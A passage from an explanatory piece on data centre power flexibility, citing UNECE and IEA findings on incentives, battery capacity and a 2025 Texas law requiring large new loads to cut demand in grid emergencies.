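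Such agreements are still rare because the savings usually go to other customers. UNECE finds that data centres make little use of their flexibility, since current incentives favour running all the time. The IEA suggests offering a faster connection to operators who agree to cut back when the grid is short of power, which many would value more than a lower bill. It also expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Operators need those batteries to smooth out swings in their own power use, but with the right payments they could also support the grid.

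Texas has gone beyond incentives with a 2025 law that requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their demand when the grid operator orders it in an emergency. The rule applies to a data centre's total load, whether the computing is used for grid planning or video generation.
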